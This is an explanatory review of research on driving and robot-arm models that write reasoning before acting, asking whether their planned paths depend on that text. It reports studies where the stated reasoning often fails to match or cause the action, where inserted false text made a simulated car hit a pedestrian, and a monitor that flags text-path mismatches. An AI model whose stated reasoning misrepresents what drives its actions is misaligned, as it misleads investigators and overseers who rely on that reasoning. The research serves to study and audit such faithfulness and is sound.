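| Rewards used | Average path error | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Match (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
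| All three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations became more plausible, scoring 45% higher, but matched the car's planned path less often, and the paths moved slightly further from the human driver's. Rewarding the match between explanation and path corrected this, but that reward checks only the action, so "slowing for a cyclist" earns the full point even if the car slows for another reason.

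Close encounters fell most when NVIDIA added the third reward, which does not depend on the text. NVIDIA did not report a version trained on that reward alone, so the table can't show how much the two text rewards contributed to safety.

### How much the reasoning helped

For its main comparison, NVIDIA gave copies of the same model different extra training on the same clips. One copy learned only paths. Another also learned short action labels such as "gentle decelerate", and a third learned the full reasoning. Each copy proposed six paths per scene. NVIDIA measured error as the average distance, over six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

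| Test | Paths only | With action labels | With full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scenes, route given | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |
| Ordinary scenes, route given | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Ordinary scenes, no route | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Ordinary scenes, no route, larger model | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |

On the hard scenes, full reasoning cut the error by 0.126 metres, or about 12%. The action labels alone account for 0.066 metres of that. A program computes these labels from the car's own motion, so they contain no reasons. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from having the model name a manoeuvre before planning it, without explaining why.

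The labels' share of the gain varies. On ordinary scenes, where the whole gain was only about 5%, the labels accounted for a third of it. In the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) instead of half a billion, they accounted for roughly 70%. In the small model without a route, they made the paths worse.

The error measure is also lenient, because it scores only whichever of six predicted paths is closest to a human's. A car can follow only one path, and nobody can know in advance which of the six will be closest. If different sentences lead to more varied paths, the closest of the six could improve while the path the car would take does not. The paper gives no error margins for these figures.

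These were open-loop tests. NVIDIA also had the model drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim, a simulator built from real recordings, and compared it with a model trained on the same clips but without reasoning.

| | Paths only | With full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17% (±3) | 11% (±2) |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4% (±3) | 3% (±2) |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km (±0.04) | 0.50 km (±0.08) |
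| Same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km (±0.11) | 0.87 km (±0.18) |

The car left the road in about 8 scenarios instead of 13, which is probably a real improvement. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this amounts to about one scenario out of 75 and could easily be chance. The other vehicles and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test could not show whether reasoning helps a car negotiate with them. NVIDIA did not report how the model with action labels performed in the simulator, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement depended on the reasons.

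### Three possible causes

Alpamayo-R1 differs from the path-only model in three ways, and any of them could improve the driving.

Alpamayo learned from explanations, which may improve its driving even if it writes none itself. For example, a label that mentions a pedestrian at the kerb may teach the network to detect pedestrians at kerbs.

Alpamayo also computes for longer when it reasons in words, because the network runs again for each token. The path generator can use the results of that extra computation, whatever the words mean.

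Finally, the model may act on the text it writes. For example, writing that it should yield to the pedestrian may cause it to plan a slower path.

| Cause of the improvement | If the trained model skips the text | If it produces meaningless filler of the same length | Does the text help explain the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from explanations | Improvement remains | Improvement remains | Not necessarily |
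| Computing longer | Improvement disappears | Improvement remains | Not necessarily |
| Acting on the text | Improvement disappears | Improvement disappears | Yes |

The causes can combine, and a test with filler would need care, because a model could drive badly just because the text was unlike any in its training. Still, the distinction matters to a regulator. If the model only learned from explanations, its maker could remove the text from the finished car without making the driving worse, and an investigator who read the text after a crash couldn't be sure it had affected the car's path. NVIDIA's comparison changed all three causes at once, so its results can't separate their effects.

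### Training with and without reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) also changed all three together but found almost no improvement. They trained a general model with 7 billion parameters on about 50,000 samples of real driving, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. They then retrained it, leaving out the reasoning, the images or the data on the car's own motion.

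| What the model had | Closed-loop score over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Images, motion data and reasoning | 92.38 |
| Images and motion data | 92.60 |
| Motion data only | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, but no past positions | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, but no past positions or current motion | 81.32 |
| Images and reasoning, but no motion or route data | 79.19 |

The model without images did as well as the others by continuing whatever the car was already doing, the shortcut that de Haan and colleagues described. The reasoning model's score fell slightly, to 91.74, after reinforcement learning. However, Song and colleagues rewarded position, speed and the format of the answer. They did not include a reward for agreement between text and path, which made a large difference in NVIDIA's training.

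The result is strong evidence that adding reasoning to the training data doesn't by itself make a model use it, but weaker evidence that reasoning can't help. Careful reasoning about what is on the road is unlikely to improve a model's score on a test it can pass without seeing the road, and NVIDIA's largest gain came on scenes chosen for their difficulty. The main results also leave out a model that had neither the motion data nor the reasoning, which would have shown whether reasoning helps when a model can't use motion data as a shortcut.

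### Turning the text on and off

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the engineering company Bosch kept a model's training fixed and changed only whether it wrote anything as it drove. They used SimLingo, an existing model that normally writes before it acts but can skip the text, and drove it repeatedly through the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in simulation.

Writing made the driving better on 32 routes and worse on 52, with no clear effect on the other 136. The researchers then trained a gate, a tiny network that predicts from SimLingo's internal state whether writing will help at each camera frame.

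| When SimLingo wrote | Routes driven successfully |
|---|---|
| Always | 66.9% |
| Never | 69.6% |
| On a random fifth of frames | 70.0% |
| When the gate chose, also about a fifth of frames | 76.2% |

The gate learned from about 400 other routes, so its success is hard to attribute to chance differences between runs. The same trained model drove in every row, so learning from explanations can't have caused the differences either. Producing the text improved the driving at some moments and worsened it at others. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of the extra computation used to produce it.

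Ling and colleagues tried switching on written reasoning for complex routes, and also at certain speeds or steering angles, but none of these rules got above 72%. A gate trained for a different driving model, CriticVLA, reached only 71.6% on SimLingo. Whether writing helps therefore seems to depend on the model as much as on the road, and Alpamayo might show a different pattern. When the researchers switched to shorter text, Chinese text or CriticVLA, writing still harmed more routes than it helped in each case, and made no clear difference on more than half.

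### Reasoning that people can't read

If words help only as a way to work through a problem, another form of reasoning might work better. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at NVIDIA, tested this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* with LCDrive, which reasons in numbers.

LCDrive proposes a movement for the next second and predicts where nearby road users will be as a result. It repeats this until it has covered five seconds of driving, works through one more possible future, and then chooses its path. Engineers can convert the proposed movements into paths on a map, but they cannot easily turn the predictions about other traffic into a form people can read.

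| Form of reasoning | Path error | Collisions within 5 s | Left the road within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 m | 2.21% | 5.28% |
| Words | 1.650 m | 0.91% | 3.01% |
| Numbers, before reinforcement learning | 1.668 m | 1.59% | 3.54% |
| Numbers, after reinforcement learning | 1.626 m | 0.84% | 3.29% |

Each model had an advantage in the comparison between words and numbers. The model that used words, a version of Alpamayo-R1, had learned from over 100 times as much driving data. LCDrive was trained with reinforcement learning, which the model with words did not get in this comparison. Tan and colleagues write that LCDrive had the lower error in every type of scenario, but in their results the model with words had the lower error in 9 of 15, including lane changes and vehicles cutting in. LCDrive did much better in general driving, which makes up 30% of the clips. All of these tests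 were open-loop.

The comparison with no reasoning is fairer, because those models used the same driving data. LCDrive's lower error there shows that reasoning can help without being readable. The content of the reasoning may still matter, since LCDrive's numbers are predictions about traffic, which the researchers trained against where road users actually went. Accurate perception may matter more than either kind of reasoning. When the researchers gave a model without step-by-step reasoning the true recent positions of nearby road users, its error fell to 1.393 metres.

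Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), another NVIDIA team, surveyed 171 papers in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* and suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training. A model could learn from explanations and then drive using shorter text, unreadable internal states or neither. With compressed reasoning, the OneVL model they cite scored 88.84 on a planning test and took 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 and 6.58 seconds with full text. Results like these give a company that wants its cars to respond quickly a reason to drop the text. If it did so to improve the driving, regulators who hoped to read the text would lose the explanation.

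### Newer versions and evidence from the road

NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 "Alpamayo 1" in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in March, according to its code page, *Alpamayo 1*. The public Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters. *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* reports that NVIDIA intended the models for training smaller ones, not for running directly in vehicles. The model card for version 1.5, *alpamayo 1 5 10b*, still lists the fall from 0.994 to 0.868 metres as the benchmark result, although NVIDIA measured it on a model with half a billion parameters.

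NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super on August 4, according to its model card, *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026). It has 34 billion parameters, 32 billion of them in the part that reasons. The newest driving version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion and is small enough to run on a car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to plan a path from a camera image. Reinforcement learning in simulation improved its driving by 48.9%, but that figure compares the model with and without this training, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps. In December NVIDIA (2026) also published a way to use Alpamayo for robot navigation.

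Alpamayo 2 Edge writes its reasoning only when needed, which saves computing time in routine driving. This fits the finding by Ling and colleagues that a model can drive better by writing less. However, it leaves some decisions without a written explanation. For example, if the model braked for a cyclist on a poster but classed the situation as routine, an investigator would have no written reasoning to examine.

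A much smaller model that doesn't use language has outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the model, a network with 68 million parameters trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. Its developers withheld the car's current speed until the network had learned to interpret the camera images, so that it wouldn't rely on copying that speed. The result shows that a model can reach Alpamayo's level in that simulator without reasoning in words. It doesn't test whether such reasoning helps, because the two systems differ in too many other ways and the small network's training included about seven hours of AlpaSim scenes.

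There is little evidence from real roads. The Alpamayo-R1 paper reports that a test car drove through city traffic without human intervention, but gives no distance, number of trips or crash rate. Its one illustrated example is a junction where the car stopped at a red light and turned when the light went green. NVIDIA did not report testing the path-only model on the same streets, and that model might have handled the junction just as well.

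## Whether driving models do what their written reasoning says

NVIDIA's training made Alpamayo's paths match its text more often, but that doesn't show that the text helped produce the paths. In 2026 several research groups tested whether the text helps produce the paths in Alpamayo and other driving models, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

### Agreement and dependence

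Suppose a model writes "nudge left, because a trash bin is sticking out into our lane" and then plans a path. A researcher can check whether the path agrees with the sentence by seeing if it goes left. To test whether the path depends on the sentence, the researcher rewrites it as "nudge right", keeps all other inputs the same, including the camera images, and has the model plan again. If the path doesn't change, the direction in the sentence wasn't affecting it.

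A toy formula shows how the two tests can come apart. Let y be how far left the path ends, in metres, with negative values for the right:

y = a·t + b·c.

Here t is 1 if the text contains "left" and −1 if it contains "right", and c is 1 if the camera images favour left and −1 if they favour right. The weights a and b set how much t and c count.

If a model has a = 0 and b = 1, rewriting its text does not change its path, but the two will nearly always agree if the model usually writes the direction that the images favour. If a model has a = 0.3 and b = 1, and its text contains "left" in a scene where the images favour the right, the path ends 0.7 metres to the right and so disagrees with the text. If the researcher changes the text to "right", the path ends 1.3 metres to the right, so the text has moved it by 0.6 metres without deciding its direction.

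*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between a model's text and its path is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. If the model derived its path from its text, the two would agree, but they can also agree perfectly when the model computes the path some other way.

### Ten models in rare scenes

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the paths driving models choose match their written reasoning. It used KITScenes LongTail, a collection of a thousand nine-second scenes from Karlsruhe and other parts of south-west Germany, chosen mainly for road closures, accidents, bad weather and other rare conditions. Ordinary scenes would have been a weak test, because a text about keeping lane and speed fits almost any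 uneventful path.

The study covered four driving models, three robot models and three general-purpose models. A program identified four actions in each model's written reasoning: steering and speed for the first three seconds, and steering and speed for the last two. It then compared these actions with the path the model planned. A separate score rated the path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the human expert.

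| Model | All four actions matched | Average match per action | Score of the model's own path | Score of its stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 (robots) | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (robots) | 44% | 77% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| OneVL (driving) | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (general) | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (general) | 33% | 71% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
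| Claude Haiku 4.5 (general) | 30% | 61% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA (driving) | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 (driving) | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER (robots) | 3% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Matching all four actions is a demanding standard, because a model that carried out each action 77% of the time would carry out all four only about 35% of the time if the actions were independent. The standard may also understate how often Alpamayo does what it wrote, because it usually writes a single sentence. For example, "Slow down for the roadworks" doesn't mention steering, so if the program assigns a steering label anyway, a mismatch on steering would be a measurement error.

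The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of a car's motion to turn the actions named in the text into a path. They scored this path in place of the one the network had planned. For eight of the ten models, the path built from the stated actions scored higher. They conclude that these models usually reason well about what to do and then fail to turn that decision into a path.

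Some of that gain may not come from the reasoning. The researchers tuned their motion model on expert driving from the same dataset, so it may produce better paths from almost any sensible command. Deriving actions from each network's own path and running them through the same motion model would show how much of the gain came from the tuning.

The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. They planned the best paths of the ten models, but those paths rarely matched the actions stated in their written reasoning. On average, the paths scored higher than the stated actions.

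The researchers then hid the text from the part of Alpamayo that plans the path, and the model's score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for version 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for version 2. AutoVLA also scored slightly higher when it wrote nothing. OneVL scored slightly lower without its internal reasoning, but its readable text can't affect the path. A separate part of the network writes that text from the internal states that determine the path. When the researchers increased the randomness until Alpamayo's text was gibberish, the paths got only moderately worse.

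This result helps with a question that NVIDIA's own comparison left open. Any gain the Alpamayo models got from training on explanations did not depend on using the text while planning in these scenes. The result doesn't rule out that the text improved some paths and worsened others, because such changes can cancel out in an average score.

### Rewriting the sentence

Researchers have to edit the written reasoning and compare the paths directly to see whether individual paths change. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the written reasoning of trained models and had them plan again from the same scene, whereas Song and colleagues had compared models trained with and without reasoning.

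One edit changed "nudge left" for a truck blocking the right side to "nudge right" for a truck blocking the left. Another contradicted the stated reason with a stock sentence about a clear road, and a third inserted a decision from a different scene. The team also tried deleting the text and replacing it with dots.

Any new wording might shift the path a little, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the resulting shift from the one caused by the edit. The table shows the remainder as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking all the cameras.

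| Model | Decision rewritten | Reason denied | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| AutoVLA | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| ORION | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% |

Changing the meaning of the written reasoning had the largest effect in Alpamayo 1.5, at 19.5%. Removing the text or replacing it with dots affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, text stating the opposite decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

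Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its text had almost no effect, but each of the three changes of meaning moved the path. This is probably because the text mostly repeats what the path planner already gets from the images, so removing it loses little, while a false text adds new information. This would also explain why hiding the text barely affected the model's score in the Karlsruhe scenes.

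Alpamayo 1.5 and R1 share a design, but version 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the written reasoning and the driving path. This training probably strengthened the connection between the two, although version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the camera images the object that each text gave as a reason, such as a parked truck. The new texts never mentioned the missing object as if it were still there. This is encouraging compared with the models in DriveBench, which described streets they hadn't been shown. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

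### Left, right and bends in the road

To test whether models drive as their reasoning says, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right and checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its written direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

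These figures may make Alpamayo look less consistent than it is. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so a check of the end point would count this as a contradiction. But the lane curved right, and relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the model had written.

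Manalu and colleagues judged direction from the path's sideways end point and don't describe correcting for bends in the road. Wagner and colleagues measured steering against the car's initial heading, so a bend could distort their results too. The problem is worst for small moves within a lane, which are common in Alpamayo's written reasoning. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns at junctions. A bend is less likely to make a left turn measure as a right turn, or the reverse.

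AutoVLA's high figure could also come from the driving instruction the model receives. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can take "left" from it, so they would agree even if the path planner ignored the text.

Yu and colleagues had people judge whether the path matched the text, using the video and an overhead view of the path. They first excluded 50 of 150 texts, mostly because these mentioned something the images didn't support. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched the text in 74 of the remaining 100. Estimates of agreement for this model thus range from 16% to 74%. The human judgments are the most convincing of these, though many of the texts were about keeping to the lane, which is easy to do.

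### A repeated word and a car that wasn't there

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the ride-hailing company Uber tested whether driving models' speed matched their written reasoning and whether it depended on that reasoning. They ran ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator.

Before it plans, ORION writes answers to three questions about the scene, the important objects and what to do. Its text agreed with its speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 ranged from 13% to 100%, so anyone who looked only at agreement would have trusted ORION more. Part of the difference was timing, because Alpamayo tended to slow down early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking.

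The researchers then swapped the text while the models drove along an empty road. Putting a model's own text back in barely changed its path, so the swapping itself wasn't disturbing the models.

One test of ORION reused a text that the model had written just before braking, although the text recommended keeping the same speed. This text shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling its words into nonsense still gave a reduction of 0.43 metres, and replacing every word with "depicts" gave a reduction of 0.85 metres.

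ORION drove faster when the researchers inserted a text about a pedestrian standing in the lane, averaging 8.2 metres per second compared with 6.5 when it used its own text. ORION's text and speed seem to agree because both come from the same images. The text does influence the path, but through its wording and length rather than its meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed in the direction the inserted text described. With "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" inserted on the empty road, it planned to travel 0.39 metres less over two seconds. When the sentence was inserted at every planning step, the car travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with the model's own text. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road made the planned distance slightly longer.

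Mistakes in Alpamayo's own written reasoning can have the same effect. On another route, it kept getting stuck while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it failed to finish in all four attempts. With the sentence about a clear road in place, it finished every time.

False text can also make Alpamayo 1.5 drive into someone. The researchers put a pedestrian in the simulated road near the kerb and inserted the sentence about a clear road. The model hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three out of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road. It had always stopped when it used its own text. When a parked car filled the lane, it still stopped despite the false text.

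Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off. The text can explain the path only if its meaning affects the path, but that also makes errors in the text more harmful, because they can cause a crash.

### Models that register a hazard and don't brake

Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't always brake when its written reasoning mentions a real hazard. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car in the CARLA simulator. Of the paths the model planned, 58% entered the space the obstacle occupied.

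Alpamayo's internal image data contained information about the obstacles. A simple program that read this data ranked a scene with an obstacle above an empty one 99.8% of the time, and the written reasoning often named the obstacle too. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the path planner used the information.

Alpamayo mostly planned to keep driving at the same speed. Removing the record of the car's past motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping in another scene's text changed it least. This resembles the shortcut that de Haan and colleagues described.

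In another test, Cercola and colleagues rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the distance the car planned to travel grew by 0.41 metres. Rotating the vehicle changes the images as well as the text, so the test doesn't isolate the text's effect. Most plans at that range also brought the car nearly to a stop already, which left little room for the text to shorten them. Still, someone reading the texts would have concluded that the car had gone from rarely stopping for the vehicle to nearly always stopping for it.

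The failure persisted when Alpamayo could keep replanning. In 13 of 24 simulated scenes where a vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake, the car slowed a little but hit the vehicle. To check whether Alpamayo could brake properly, the researchers gave the path planner the obstacle's exact position and pushed it towards stopping short. Collisions fell from 13 to none without retraining. The planner could produce a safe stop, but the images and text did not influence it enough to make it do so.

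The driving model Senna had a similar problem. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a hazard, though it often described the stopped vehicle.

### Why the results for Alpamayo seem to conflict

The measured effects of text on Alpamayo 1.5's plans differ less between studies than the overall results suggest. The model seems to act on its text in Uber's experiments and mostly ignore it in the other studies. However, rewriting the decision moved a planned path by 0.64 metres on average in the KAIST study, and the sentence about a stationary car shortened a two-second plan by 0.39 metres in Uber's. Uber's car drove at up to 8.5 metres per second, or 17 metres in two seconds, so even there the word "stop" did not bring the car close to a stop within a single plan.

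The large effect came from repetition. Each new plan started from a car that was going a little slower, and Alpamayo's plans depend heavily on recent speed. Small reductions could therefore add up to 20 metres, with much of the effect coming through the car's own motion record. Manalu and colleagues changed the text for one plan at a time, so their test couldn't detect this build-up.

The studies also measured different things. Uber's measured speed, while the count of 71 in 155 concerns steering, where a small move can be hard to detect on a bend. Blanking the cameras is also an awkward baseline, because it has little effect on planned speed compared with removing the motion record. A text effect that is 19.5% of the camera effect therefore doesn't mean that the text accounts for a fifth of the path.

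Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects they measured are probably upper bounds. Alpamayo was trained on real camera images, so it may interpret an unfamiliar simulator's images less accurately and rely more on the text. The KAIST study used real footage. But the simulator can't fully explain the difference in results, because Cercola and colleagues also used CARLA and found that the text had little influence on braking.

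The effect of a sentence in the model's reasoning seems to depend on what else is in view. On an empty road, the images contain nothing to outweigh a sentence about a stationary car, but a false sentence had no effect when a real car filled the lane. It isn't clear why Alpamayo always stopped for the parked car in Uber's study but ran into so many of the obstacles in the other study. Part of the reason may be that the car it was driving in Uber's study started about 60 metres away and never went faster than 19 mph.

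Studies of real footage can also overstate the text's influence. *Lost in Fog* (2026), by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes with noise, fog and other damage to the images. According to Yu and colleagues, the model's paths moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it didn't. Heavy fog could have changed both the reason and the path, so this result is not evidence that one caused the other.

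### What an auditor could infer from the text

Wagner and colleagues think auditors can trust a driving model's written reasoning more than people commonly assume. They argue that when the text and the path differ, the text usually describes the better action, so it isn't covering up a worse plan. Manalu and colleagues doubt that the text can serve as an explanation, because even plausible text that responds to changes in the scene may not account for what the car does.

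For an investigator who wants to know why a car acted as it did, Manalu and colleagues have the stronger argument. If a car hits a barrier after writing that it would steer around it, the text shows that the network had identified a good response, but not why the car went straight on. Wagner and colleagues' argument also fails for the two Alpamayo models, whose paths were better than their written reasoning. Wagner and colleagues themselves note that the written reasoning may differ from what the model computes internally.

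But the text can be useful without being an explanation. In the first example, it would give engineers a reason to check how the network produces paths before they retrain its perception. A mismatch between the text and the path can also be a warning sign. Among the 100 texts that Yu and colleagues accepted, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did.

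A monitor built to catch such mismatches automatically uses another AI model to compare the text with the path and the shape of the lane. The best version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. That is promising, but the monitor needs a detailed map and texts that people have already checked. Only 16 of 42 texts about changing lanes passed that check, compared with 40 of 52 about following the car ahead.

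A certifier could question a driving model, get good answers and still learn little about how it drives. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. Across the models, the accuracy of the answers did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the paths.

For the models in these studies, an auditor could infer roughly the following:

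| Model | What its text is good for | What an auditor should not infer |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Predicting whether the car will speed up or slow down, in the simulator it trained on | That the stated reason influenced the speed |
| AutoVLA | Predicting larger moves to the left or right | That the path depends much on the stated reason |
| OneVL | A rough guide to what the network has worked out | That the text contributed to the path |
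| Alpamayo-R1 | Possible clues to its decision | That a change in the stated reason would reliably change the path |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Clues to why it slowed down, especially when no real obstacle dominates the view | That it will brake for a hazard because it has named it |
| Alpamayo 2 | Comparing its stated actions with its path | That the text influenced the path, since hiding it made little difference |
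| Senna | Checking whether it has noticed a hazard | That it will brake for the hazard |
| The robot and general-purpose models in the Karlsruhe test | Finding out what the model can work out about a scene | That the planned path carries it out |

Better driving doesn't imply better written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of outputs from the driving model Alpamayo, taken before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model with a reward that checks each link in the chain from images to description, reason, manoeuvre and path. It scored 4% higher on consistency than a model trained only to match its text to its path, and it responded more to edited images of rare events. A text can still pass all of these checks without having produced the path.

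An investigator with access to the model and the recorded inputs could test a single explanation directly. Suppose Alpamayo 1.5 stops at a bus shelter that displays a photograph of a cyclist, and writes "stop for the cyclist". The investigator could replay the last few seconds twice, first replacing that sentence with one saying the road is clear, then restoring the sentence and editing out the photograph. If the car drives on in the first replay, the text helped to cause the stop. If it drives on only in the second, the photograph caused the stop and the text merely described it.

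## Robot arms that write out a plan before moving

Unlike a car in traffic, a robot arm at a table can pause for a second before each movement. A person can interrupt it, and if it drops an object, someone can put the object back and let it try again. Researchers can therefore repeat a task hundreds of times on a real arm and count how often it succeeds with and without written reasoning.

### One task, line by line

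Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a vision-language-action model to write several lines of text before it moves. The reasoning is "embodied" because it covers where the robot and the objects are, as well as what to do. Suppose the task is to put a carrot in a red bowl, and the arm has already picked up the carrot. The model writes:

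| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl |
| Plan | Go to the carrot, grasp it, go to the bowl, let go |
| Current sub-task | The gripper has the carrot, so go to the bowl |
| Next movement | The bowl is to the right, so move right |
| Gripper | Its position in the camera image, in pixels |
| Objects | The name of each object and the corners of a box around it |

The model then outputs the movement. It produces about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for a model that outputs only the movement. To save time, it reuses parts of the text, such as the plan, for five steps.

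The training data consisted of 60,000 recordings of people steering the arm by remote control. Programs found the objects and the gripper in each image and worked out which way the arm moved next. Google's language model Gemini then wrote a plan and short reasons to fit those movements. As with Alpamayo's labels, nobody asked the operators for their reasons.

Zawalski's team compared the model with two others. One was OpenVLA, which is the same kind of model and was trained on the same recordings, but without the text. The other was a version of the model that wrote only about sub-tasks. Each model made 314 attempts on a real arm, about half of them with the camera in an unfamiliar position.

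| Model | Success, familiar camera view | Success, new camera view |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| Reasoning about sub-tasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Full reasoning | 66% | 64% |

Many of the tasks involved unfamiliar objects or instructions, such as picking up anything that isn't yellow. Writing out the full reasoning raised success by 22 points with one camera view and 34 with the other, far more than chance would explain. With the familiar camera view, writing only about sub-tasks added 4 points, which could be chance. Most of the gain with that view appeared only when the model also had to write down movements and positions, the parts of the reasoning least like an explanation.

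### When a person corrects the plan

In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the arm reached for a hammer. The model's text had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver, which suggests that the error was in recognising the object, not in moving the arm. Zawalski and colleagues warn that this kind of diagnosis isn't certain, because the model can write one plan and carry out another.

They also tested whether correcting the text would correct the arm's movements. They chose some of the hardest tasks and let a person interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the model's text to fit the remark, and the arm used the new text for five steps. The model's success rate rose from 32% to 80%. ChatGPT also worked such remarks into the instructions for OpenVLA and a much larger model, RT-2-X, but both gained less from them.

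The result is good evidence that the text can steer the arm, but weaker evidence that the text helped the person, because anyone watching could see the arm going for the hammer. The researchers did not compare people who read the text with people who only watched. The method also depends on the arm moving slowly. A passenger in a self-driving car would seldom have time to phrase a correction before the car reached an obstacle.

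### Training with the text and leaving it out

These results had the same three possible causes as Alpamayo's: the model had learned from the text, computed for longer, and could act on what it wrote. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested these causes separately. One version of the model trained with the reasoning randomly left out of some examples, so that it could act without writing. Another first learned to write reasoning, then trained only on movements. A third wrote meaningless filler instead of reasoning.

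| Model | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| Trained with reasoning, writes it | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Trained with reasoning randomly left out, doesn't write | 89.4% | 60.4% |
| Learned reasoning first, doesn't write | 87.1% | 69.4% |
| Filler | 78.9% to 79.8% | Not tested |

Each simulation figure is based on 4,500 attempts per model. In these tests, a model trained on reasoning kept most of the benefit when it stopped writing its reasoning out before moving. Filler in place of reasoning made the arm perform slightly worse, so longer computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

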